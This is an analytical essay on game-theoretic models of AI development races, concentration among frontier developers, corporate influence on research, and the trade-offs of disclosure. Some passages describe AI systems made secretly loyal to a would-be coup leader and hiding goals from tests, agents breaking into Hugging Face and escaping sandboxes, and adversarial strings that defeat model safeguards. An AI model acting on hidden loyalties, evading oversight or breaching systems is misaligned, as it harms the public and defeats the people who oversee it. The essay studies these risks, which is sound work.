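The winner builds the AI. With probability *s*, the winner's own level of safety, the AI works as intended. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts every team equally. A team values the possible outcomes as follows:

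- its own safe win: 1
- a rival's safe win: 1 − *e*
- a disaster: 0

The number *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The range *m* determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If *m* is 10, that extra point rarely makes up for lower capability, but if *m* is 0.1, a team with no precautions always beats one with full precautions.

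Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

### When no team knows any capability

In the simplest case, teams do not even know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work.

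Since the teams all know equally little, they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/*m*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/*m*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now less safe by ε, so the team loses ε/*n*.

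In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/*m* = 1/*n*, or *s* = *m*/(*ne*). If *m*/(*ne*) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With *m* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose *s* = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Three teams each choose 1/3, and the risk is about 67%. With ten teams it is 90%. A team benefits from its own precautions only if it wins, which becomes less likely as rivals join, while the boost it gets from cutting precautions stays the same.

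### When every team knows every capability

Now suppose that everyone can see that one team has a capability of 0.9 and the other 0.6, and that *e* = 1. If the leader chose *s* = 0.4, it would score 0.5. The other team could then win by choosing a safety level just under 0.1. That would give it almost a 10% chance of a safe win, which it prefers to a rival's victory because the latter is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.6. The other team can match that score only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster.

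A follower can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level below *s* − lead, where *s* is the leader's safety level and the lead is the difference in capability. Overtaking is therefore worth at most *s* − lead to the follower, while staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader is secure if *s* − lead is no larger than *s*(1 − *e*), which means that *s* can be at most lead/*e*. The leader chooses this maximum, or 1 if lead/*e* is greater than 1.

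The average lead of the best team over the second-best is *m*/(*n* + 1), and the paper's general formula for the average risk in this case is 1 − *m*/(*e*(*n* + 1)). With *m* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams give an average lead of 1/3 and an average risk of about 67%, and three teams give a lead of 1/4 and a risk of 75%. More teams make the race riskier here because the top two tend to be closer together.

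Armstrong and colleagues also solved an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability and chooses *s* = *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1). Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| *m* | *e* | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
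| 2 | 1 | 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

In the first two rows, risk rises when teams learn their own capability and doesn't rise further when they also learn about their rivals. When two teams know only their own capability, each chooses *s* = *c*/2. The weakest teams cut their precautions most, so the possible scores fall within a range half as wide as before. A small cut is then twice as likely to move a team ahead of its rival. Even a team with the highest possible capability chooses only 1/2, the level every team chose when none knew any team's capability.

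A larger *m* lowers the risk in all three cases, because skimping on safety helps a team less. A smaller *e* also lowers it, because losing to a safe rival is less bad. When *e* is 0.5, the race is safer if teams know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own, since a team with a clear lead can be careful and still win. The abstract's claim that danger increases the more the teams know is too strong. In this model, the race is never riskier when teams don't know even their own capabilities than when they do, but once they know their own, learning about their rivals' can lower the risk.

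The rule that more rivals increase the risk also has an exception. If *m* = 4, *e* = 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, adding a third team lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against two rivals than against one.

### What the model leaves out

"Information" in this model means a team's standing in the race. If a company publishes how its agents escaped from a sandbox, or how it monitors them, rivals may learn nothing about how far ahead it is. The model therefore gives some support to withholding results about capabilities, but gives no reason against disclosing safety practices. Documents often mix the two. The results of a hacking test, for example, show both how dangerous an AI model is and how capable its developer is.

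Teams in the model also can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could build trust, merge or agree to take more precautions, but they don't work out whether such an agreement would last. The model has no outside reviewer to inspect the winner's precautions or make it wait, so its safety depends entirely on what it gains from being careful.

In the model, the race has a single finish and only the winner can cause a disaster, but the break-in at Hugging Face showed that a developer can do damage long before it wins.

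The percentages are not forecasts. The 67% figure assumes that a company would consider a competitor's safe success as bad as a catastrophe that also hits the company itself, which few companies are likely to do. The direction of the effects is more useful than their size, and it is one reason some people want fewer developers. But the model treats each extra team as a complete new competitor, whereas splitting up a company would divide its staff and chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that covers this case by holding the industry's total resources fixed. In that model, dividing the resources among more developers shifts them toward speed.

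### Adding luck

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. The paper is about two states developing a dangerous military technology, but the basic trade-off is the same. A side whose score is higher by *k* has a 1/(1 + exp(−*dk*)) chance of winning, where *d* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, that chance is 52% if *d* is 1, 73% if *d* is 10, and almost 100% if *d* is 100.

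More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety does more to improve a developer's chance of winning. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. When both sides learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less hard, or that they are close and cut safety. In an example with *m* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (*d*) reaches about 6, and riskier above that. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but this is of little practical use because a developer can hardly avoid learning what its own models can do.

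Whether openness about capabilities is dangerous therefore depends on how decisive the AI race is, and the evidence is mixed. Extra training compute brings fairly predictable benefits, which suggests that the race is highly decisive. But newcomers have caught up with established leaders, so a small lead has not settled the race so far.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. They illustrate the danger of public knowledge with the space race. The Americans learned from the public launch of Sputnik that they were close behind, and they sped up. These cases fit the model well, but the paper uses only four cases in its main comparison,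 which is too few to test the model.

They also consider a version in which the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests along the way. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because being careful slows each side down as much as before but has less effect on whether its own victory is safe. This version is closer to the AI industry, where several companies run risky tests at once.

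### Leaders, laggards and time

Teams in these models choose their level of safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), instead models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Each state can observe the other's progress.

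In this model, risk depends on the competitors' relative positions as well as their number, and an uneven race can be more dangerous than a close one. If enmity is high and the laggard still has a fair chance of winning, it may gamble on technology it barely understands. The leader may also act early, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. Once the laggard catches up, it can achieve the same performance more safely, and the risk falls. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is very weak, the laggard waits, and the risk rises when it draws level. Stafford and colleagues find that among three competitors, two leaders and one laggard can be the safest arrangement at intermediate levels of enmity and laggard capability.

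Better safety can even increase the overall risk. In one example, with *e* = 0.3, the laggard holds back if using its most powerful version carries more than about a 17% risk of disaster per attempt. If a safety improvement lowers that risk from just above 17% to just below it, the laggard goes ahead, and the overall risk jumps. Large enough improvements make everyone safer.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea of a reckless laggard. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants found unsafe development more attractive when it offered a chance to recover from a disadvantage, even at substantial risk to themselves. The finding comes from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so it is only modest evidence about how companies behave.

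### When rivals can respond to each other

A firm can slow down more easily if its rival will notice and do the same. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop developing for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly, a firm that stops falls behind and still faces the danger its rival creates. Both may then keep racing forever, which makes a disaster certain. Finding out somewhat faster does not always help, because it can lead firms that only partly trust each other to each wait for proof that the other has stopped.

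In a second model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and a disaster becomes possible when AI capabilities get ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race:

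- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and a safe pace can last.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, both firms racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium.

With *g* = 1/2, α = 2 and β = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off at a safe pace. But in one example, if the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. So the leader will slow down only if it expects its rival to slow down too.

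Secrecy about unreleased models makes this harder. If a firm's progress stays hidden for six months and *g* is 1/2, the firm can gain a lead of three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. At intermediate levels of danger, a safe pace lasts only if the delay before rivals see each other's progress is short enough. Knowing a rival's capabilities therefore improves safety in this model, whereas it often reduces safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams cannot respond to what they learn about each other.

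Agreements can also include an exchange, as in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), where the leader shares other technical discoveries if the laggard gives up one kind of technology. Such a deal can sometimes last without enforcement because both sides gain from keeping it. But when the rewards of leading are high, whether it works depends on how far ahead the leader is.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay before rivals learn of a firm's progress. This would work only if the evaluator were allowed to tell rivals something about unreleased models, which the terms of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI prohibit.

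## What concentration does to safety

In most models of an AI race, extra rivals make a disaster more likely. But these models don't show that having fewer frontier developers would be safer overall, because they leave out whether anyone outside a company can find its mistakes and what its leaders might do with a very powerful system.

### The case for having few developers

Supporters of a concentrated industry can argue that a few companies will reach an agreement more easily than many, and that inspectors and security staff will have fewer places to cover. They can add that a company with money and a lead over its rivals can spend time and money on safety, and that researchers who want to make the strongest models safe have to work on those models.

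An agreement is more likely to hold among a few companies than among many. Three companies form three pairs that have to trust each other, while ten form 45. If each company has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 86% with three companies but only 36% with 20. Skilled evaluators are also scarce, and with fewer companies they have less to cover. Thieves also have fewer places to try to steal a leading model's weights.

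But having few companies doesn't give them a reason to want an agreement to hold back their products. Competition law may also prevent one, because such an agreement between rivals can look like a cartel. And the leaders could not pause for long on their own, because open-weight models have trailed the best public models by only a few months, and their developers could keep working during a pause.

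### What leading companies did with their lead

Some companies have used a lead to be careful. Anthropic says it chose to use the first version of Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and it released Claude only after ChatGPT had come out. OpenAI, which was ahead at the time, also held GPT-4 back for about six months.

Longer-term promises have been less reliable. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

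Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if it could not meet its own safety requirements for them. In February 2026, it replaced this policy with one under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy also relies on risk reports and published plans for safety work.

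One sensible argument for the change is that if Anthropic stops while an equally capable and less careful rival carries on, the danger remains and Anthropic has less influence over it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. But a promise to pause matters most in a close race, and the new version no longer requires a pause in that situation. Outsiders also can't easily check how large Anthropic's lead is while its rivals keep their strongest models private.

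Companies still stop some work after accidents, as Anthropic did when it suspended its hacking tests in July 2026. But on this record, a lead has allowed some months of caution and some good research, and companies have cut back on safety when it conflicted with competition or product plans.

A defender of concentration could reply that no company has had a large and secure lead, so nobody has tested the claim. That is fair, but it makes the argument a case for a single dominant developer. Today's industry may have the drawbacks of both concentration and competition, since it leaves outsiders behind while each company still feels it can't slow down.

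### Who can study the strongest models

The claim that safety research needs strong models has better support. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. It classed 1,178 of them, with the help of a language model, as work on safety and reliability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for this work than any of the six universities. Such work made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

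Citations measure attention more than quality, and famous companies get more of it. Still, outsiders could not have done some of these companies' research, such as Anthropic's experiments on models it had not yet released.

This is a good reason to give safety researchers access to strong models, but that access doesn't require AI development to be concentrated in a few companies. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend structured access, in which a developer lets outsiders study a model under agreed conditions without handing it over.

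Outsiders without such access fall behind. Besiroglu and colleagues compared the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference. Groups with company members had hardware about five times as powerful as other groups, and around 30% of company teams had more powerful hardware than the best-equipped academic teams. In the 25 largest areas of machine learning, a 10% rise in the use of words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers written only by academics. This correlation may not be causal, since a subject with commercial promise could attract both chips and companies, but it is consistent with academics moving away from subjects that need a lot of computing.

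Marciniak observes that researchers can have full academic freedom and still lack the means to test a company's claims. Cloud companies often give universities free computing time, which helps but makes researchers depend on companies they may need to criticise. More chips would not be enough because, as Strauss and colleagues point out, only the companies can see how millions of people use their models and which safety failures those users run into.

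### Who chooses the questions

Companies could also affect safety by influencing what everyone else studies. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) searched 1.84 million papers in a public archive for work on AI, used software to sort the words in the AI papers into 557 topics, and measured how varied the research was each year up to August 2020.

For each pair of topics, one of their measures multiplies the two topics' shares by the distance between them, meaning how different they are, and then adds up the results. With only two topics, at a distance of 1, an even split scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a 90–10 split scores 0.09. On this measure, the variety of AI research grew a lot after 2012 and stopped growing from 2017. A measure that ignored how many papers each topic had gave a different and less consistent picture.

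Companies took part in a narrower range of research than other institutions. Klinger and colleagues drew repeated random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, and the company samples were less varied on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, image recognition, advertising, recommendation systems and computing hardware. Universities did relatively more research on health and on the legal and ethical effects of AI. But companies also did relatively more on an important safety subject, adversarial attacks, in which someone fools a model with specially designed inputs.

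The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations using 18 statistical tests that adjusted for the number of papers each published. Companies' research was narrower in most of the tests, but only five of the results were statistically significant (a t-value of about 2). MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft. Those four universities work closely with companies, so corporate influence might explain their narrowness, but so might a shared interest in the method that was working best.

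Papers with company authors received about twice as many citations as others, even after Klinger and colleagues controlled for topic and year. This gives companies a way to steer the field without writing most of its papers. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show that companies did steer it. Researchers may have followed the companies' work because its results were good.

Money is a more direct form of influence. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies with tobacco companies, which spent decades funding research that would distract people from the harm of smoking. They looked up 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and checked whether any of 14 large technology companies had funded them:

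| Group | Funded by a large technology company | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as a share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All professors | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Professors working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| Professors with a paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

The funding of 118 professors is unknown, so the share of all professors with such funding could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the 118 had it, to 73%, if all of them did. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs, internships and student grants, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known finances had some tie to the industry.

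Other AI professors were just as likely as those who study ethics to have company money, so the table gives no sign that companies single out ethics researchers. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that a professor who hopes for a grant may avoid questions the funder would dislike, perhaps without noticing. This is plausible, but their study counts funding and doesn't compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. They don't claim that companies set out to corrupt anyone, though they note that the tobacco companies' intentions became known only through documents from lawsuits.

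The evidence of pressure inside companies is clearer. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". In late 2020 Google objected to a paper on the risks of large language models, and within months Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its AI ethics team, no longer worked there. Google said that Gebru had resigned and that Mitchell had broken its code of conduct. Both women said the company had forced them out.

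Readers of a paper often could not tell who had funded it. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found that few papers voluntarily disclosed conflicts of interest. NeurIPS began requiring a funding statement that year.

Companies are especially prominent in the most influential research. In the doctoral thesis *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) examined highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference. The share with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 71% in 2018 and 2019. Birhane also recorded which qualities the papers presented as valuable, and performance was the most common. Highly cited papers are not representative of all research, and a company author may have had little say in a joint project. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) criticises earlier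 work for measuring influence by the share of authors from companies, and instead traces how ideas spread from paper to paper. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that company-funded papers are also more inward-looking and more focused on recent work.

### What company safety research leaves out

Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and summaries of all their generative AI papers for high-risk uses and effects of released products. They found such subjects in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. They conclude that companies severely neglect these risks. Their counts by subject give a more mixed picture. The last column shows how many papers the companies would have produced if they had covered each subject as often as the universities did, given that they published 1,527 papers to the universities' 3,578:

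| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Company papers at the universities' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Audits and disclosure standards | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| False answers and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 12 |

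Companies wrote much less than universities about misinformation and medicine, and twice as much as expected about false answers and coding errors. They may have mainly studied faults that annoy paying customers and given less attention to harm to other people. But some of the numbers are very small, and universities neglected several of the subjects too. A keyword search also misses relevant papers that use other words, and the researchers left out the companies' system cards.

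Strauss and colleagues blame commercial interests and a preoccupation with "speculative future dangers", such as AI systems that act on their own. They wrote before the incidents of 2026. Research on how models behave before release looks much less speculative now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. The companies may have been right to study it, but their focus on it still leaves other subjects to people who can't see the data.

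### When one company's mistake spreads

If most people rely on the same few models, one fault can affect them all at once. Something similar happened with security software in July 2024, when a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, stopping flights and hospital appointments around the world. Klinger and colleagues argue that research faces a similar risk, because a field that relies entirely on one method has no alternative if that method turns out to have a serious flaw.

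Having many companies lowers some risks and raises others. Suppose that each company has a 10% chance per year of a serious fault. If one company serves everybody, there is a 10% chance that everybody suffers. If ten companies serve a tenth of the public each and their faults are independent, it is almost impossible that everybody suffers in the same year, but there is a 65% chance that somebody does. Ten companies are therefore clearly better when people can recover from the faults, but much worse when any one company could inflict a disaster on the whole world.

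In practice the faults are not independent, because developers use similar methods and data and hire from one another. Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that strings of odd characters designed to defeat the safeguards of free, downloadable models also worked, to varying degrees, on products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Having more companies therefore gives less protection than calculated, unless they build their systems in different ways from one another.

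### Using AI to seize power

Stix and colleagues feared that a company executive could use AI to stage a coup with very few human helpers. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in more detail how this could happen. They consider AI systems that are better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials would be most likely to misuse these systems.

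Advanced AI could make a coup easier in three ways. First, a leader could replace people with AI workers, or soldiers with robots, that obey only that leader. Second, a developer could train systems to be secretly loyal to one person. If those systems helped build their successors, they could eventually pass the loyalty on to the ones that governments and armies use. Researchers have already trained small-scale examples of models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Third, a few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover or hack into military equipment. Plotters would not need to control a whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions.

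Concentration matters most to the last of these. Davidson and colleagues expect the danger to be greatest if one project gets far ahead, which could happen once AI systems do AI research better than people. Rivals with similar systems could notice a plot, detect secret loyalties and help a government resist. The leading project could also be run by a government. In Davidson and colleagues' example, the US government brings all frontier development together in 2030 under one director, who replaces his staff with AI systems and makes every new model secretly loyal to him. The usual security tests miss these loyalties because nobody outside the project still understands its technology.

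*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a slower route, in which a leading company or country uses a temporary advantage to become permanently dominant, for example by filing huge numbers of patents or shaping regulation in its favour. This doesn't require robots or a secret plot, and companies already try to influence regulation.

The argument that a group could use AI to stage a coup depends on several things that have not happened. AI systems would have to become far more capable, one group would have to control the best of them, and armies would have to trust the systems or fail to keep them out. The systems would also have to obey that group reliably enough for it to count on them to overthrow a government.

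Readers of Davidson and colleagues' summary also objected that, if AI systems might take power for themselves, a human takeover could be the lesser evil because it would end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. Each percentage point of probability that moves from AI takeover to human takeover then saves 0.9 points of expected value, and each point that moves from no takeover to human takeover loses 0.1. On these numbers, a higher chance of human takeover is an improvement if more than a tenth of the increase comes from a lower chance of AI takeover.

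One reply in the discussion is that a human coup would mostly replace a future with no takeover. People planning a coup would have to hand a lot of power to their AI systems while keeping other humans away from the controls, which would give a disloyal system an ideal opportunity to take over. If the systems gave the power back, they were probably safe to begin with. The 10% figure is also little more than a guess, and one of the summary's own claims is that rule by a single person might be even worse than rule by AI. The objection is useful mainly as a warning that a measure against one danger can increase the other.

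Another reader worried that leaders would use the fear of a coup as an excuse to put their own allies in charge of AI companies. Any government supervision carries this risk, which is a reason to divide it among several bodies.

### Concentration, or concentration without scrutiny?

Marciniak argues that the risk to people's rights is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, the provider makes decisions in secret, and nobody can effectively review them. He does not consider a company's size wrong in itself. Breaking up companies could make a provider easier to replace, but it would do little to reduce secrecy or improve review.

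Much of the evidence on research supports this view. Outsiders can't check claims about the strongest models mainly because they lack access and independent money. Splitting a frontier developer in two would give them neither, and it could speed up the race. But separating a developer from a parent company that owns chips, such as DeepMind from Google, wouldn't add another developer, and it would stop one company from controlling both the model and the computers that rivals rent. The new company would have to find chips elsewhere, though, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

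Public computing power would help if researchers used it for questions that companies neglect. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest studying how large models work inside, testing their safety and security, and building models for purposes with little commercial value, such as research on neglected tropical diseases. A government that used the same chips to build its own frontier model would add a competitor, and one that took over the existing developers would create the kind of project Davidson and colleagues fear.

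Inspection most directly addresses hidden mistakes and secret loyalties, and it works on large companies as well as small ones. But it can't make up for every kind of concentration. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power, and think that those enforced from outside, such as government oversight, would be harder to remove. Inspectors also need to understand the systems they inspect, which is easier if other developers have similar systems and other employers have trained similar experts. The danger of a coup is therefore a good reason not to let the industry shrink to one developer, however well it is inspected.

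## The case for and against disclosure

An inspector can find a developer's mistakes, but somebody still has to decide who else may hear about them. A developer can disclose many kinds of information, and it can tell the public, its rivals, a government or a few reviewers. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which should be closed. That is more useful than arguing about openness in general, because each kind of information has its own benefits and dangers:

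| Information | What outsiders could do with it | Main danger of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Repeat the work and find mistakes | Rivals catch up, including careless ones |
| Weights | Study and adapt the model | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies |
| Capability results | Prepare for what the model can do | Rivals learn how far ahead or behind they are |
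| Safety techniques | Make other models safer | Attackers learn what they have to get past |
| Test results | Judge whether a model is safe enough to use | Attackers learn where the model is weak |
| Incidents | Check their own systems for the same fault | Others copy the attack |

Disclosing to a smaller audience reduces most of these dangers. For example, a government preparing for cyberattacks needs to know what the strongest unreleased model can do, but companies can tell it in confidence. A smaller audience also reduces the benefits, because a handful of reviewers will usually find fewer mistakes than thousands of readers, and nobody else can check the reviewers' work.

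### Openness in the short and long term

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early attempt to sort out these cases in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals.

He judged the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly good. Free code and ideas spread quickly, more people can use them, and fewer people waste effort inventing the same thing twice. Companies had reasons to publish at the time, such as attracting researchers, which weakened the objection that they would invent less if rivals could copy their inventions for free. Attracting researchers has since become a much weaker reason to publish.

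Bostrom considered two long-term problems: keeping very powerful AI under control, and preventing a small group from using it only for its own benefit. Openness helps with the second problem because more people have the technology, but it may make the first worse by shrinking the leader's lead. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead. It can spend up to six months on extra precautions and still finish first. If publishing its methods lets rivals make up four of those months, it has only two months left for precautions. On the other hand, outside researchers can work on the safety of the newest systems only if they know how those systems work.

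The case for disclosure also depends on whose interests count. If openness brings powerful AI sooner, people alive today may gain the most, for example from medicines they would otherwise not live to see. A delay of a few years would do little harm to future generations, while a catastrophe could take everything from them, so anyone who gives their interests equal weight will care more about safety than speed.

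Bostrom thought that openness about safety measures and about a developer's goals was plausibly good for both present and future generations. He also thought that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race to develop advanced AI closer. That would make it more likely that no developer could win while using a safety method that took time or limited performance.

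This division is hard to apply. Safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. The method then made chatbots good enough to sell, so publishing it as a safety technique also helped rivals improve their products. Goals are easier to share, but a company can misstate them or change its mind, as OpenAI did about openness.

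### Attackers and defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe focused more on misuse than on races to develop AI. They asked when publishing AI research helps people trying to prevent harm more than it helps attackers.

In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw often tells the software's maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. This tends to favour defenders, since the maker can send an update to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that the same would be true of their own work. In their framework, the effect of publishing depends on several factors:

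- whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway
- how well attackers and defenders can each understand and use it
- whether publication leads people to work on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and how widely it can spread

Suppose 20 criminals would discover a method of attack even if no one published it. Publishing it raises their number to 200 but also leads to a fix. If each criminal attacks once and the fix stops 95% of the attacks, 10 succeed instead of 20, so publishing reduces the number of successful attacks. If the fix stops only half, 100 succeed. Publishing is better in this example only if the fix stops more than 90% of attacks.

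Fixes for AI misuse may well be incomplete, because the weakness is often in people or institutions. A software update can't make readers better at spotting a model's convincing lies. Flaws in the models themselves can also be hard to repair. Zou, Wang and colleagues found strings of characters that defeat models' safeguards, and told the affected companies before publishing them in 2023. The companies could block those strings, but anyone could use the published method to generate new ones.

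### What disclosure can achieve

Developers make mistakes that their own staff miss. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the danger from automating its own research, relying partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR (2026) reviewed this assessment in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

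A supporter of secrecy could answer that Anthropic needed only one competent reviewer, not the whole public, to learn this. But because Anthropic had published its reasoning, other people could compare it with METR's criticism and decide who was right.

Lawmakers need information too. According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony in September 2026 about the Hugging Face break-in and how to anticipate similar incidents. He could draw on METR's own investigation, which OpenAI had requested. Companies can also brief officials in confidence, which protects secrets better, but the officials then hear only the company's side and may be unable to check it with independent experts.

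If AI companies will each slow down only when their rivals do, they need information about one another. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January to improve its security and safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or would see the training start. The post still accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its share prospectus in October, and a false statement there carries legal risk. A rival deciding whether to slow down too would want better proof.

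OpenAI has suggested one kind of proof, the blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196*. By late November it had published figures on how the perplexity of its pre-trained models had improved over time, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed using such figures to track the industry's pace. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Publishing the figure reveals little about a company's methods, but companies would have to measure perplexity in the same way, and it does not reflect post-training. Rivals would also have to believe the figures. If they did, they might find that they were close together and race harder, as some of the mathematical models of competition predict.

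Disclosure also lets people hold a company to its promises. In February 2026, readers of Anthropic's safety policy could see that the company had removed its promise to pause, and they criticised it for doing so. A developer that had never promised anything faced no such criticism. Voluntary disclosure therefore holds mostly the more open companies accountable, which gives the others a reason to stay quiet. A rule that applied to every developer would avoid this.

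### What disclosure can cost

Some information would help criminals directly, such as a full account of how a model improved the design of a virus. A developer rarely has to publish that much. It can tell the public which dangerous tasks the model could do and how much it helped beginners, and show the details to vetted experts. It can't separate the safe parts of a model's weights from the dangerous parts in the same way. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the dangerous abilities along with the useful ones, and can train away the model's refusals.

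The worry that disclosure helps rivals is most convincing for information that is close to step-by-step instructions. It weakens as the information ages, since hiding a method achieves little once every frontier developer has rediscovered it. Publishing after a delay can therefore meet much of this objection, but a company that sets its own delay can always find a reason to extend it.

Disclosure can also help thieves, even when a company discloses only to reviewers, because thieves can then target the reviewers. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. Few non-profits can spend as much on security as a frontier developer, so it makes sense for reviewers to read the most sensitive material on the developer's own machines.

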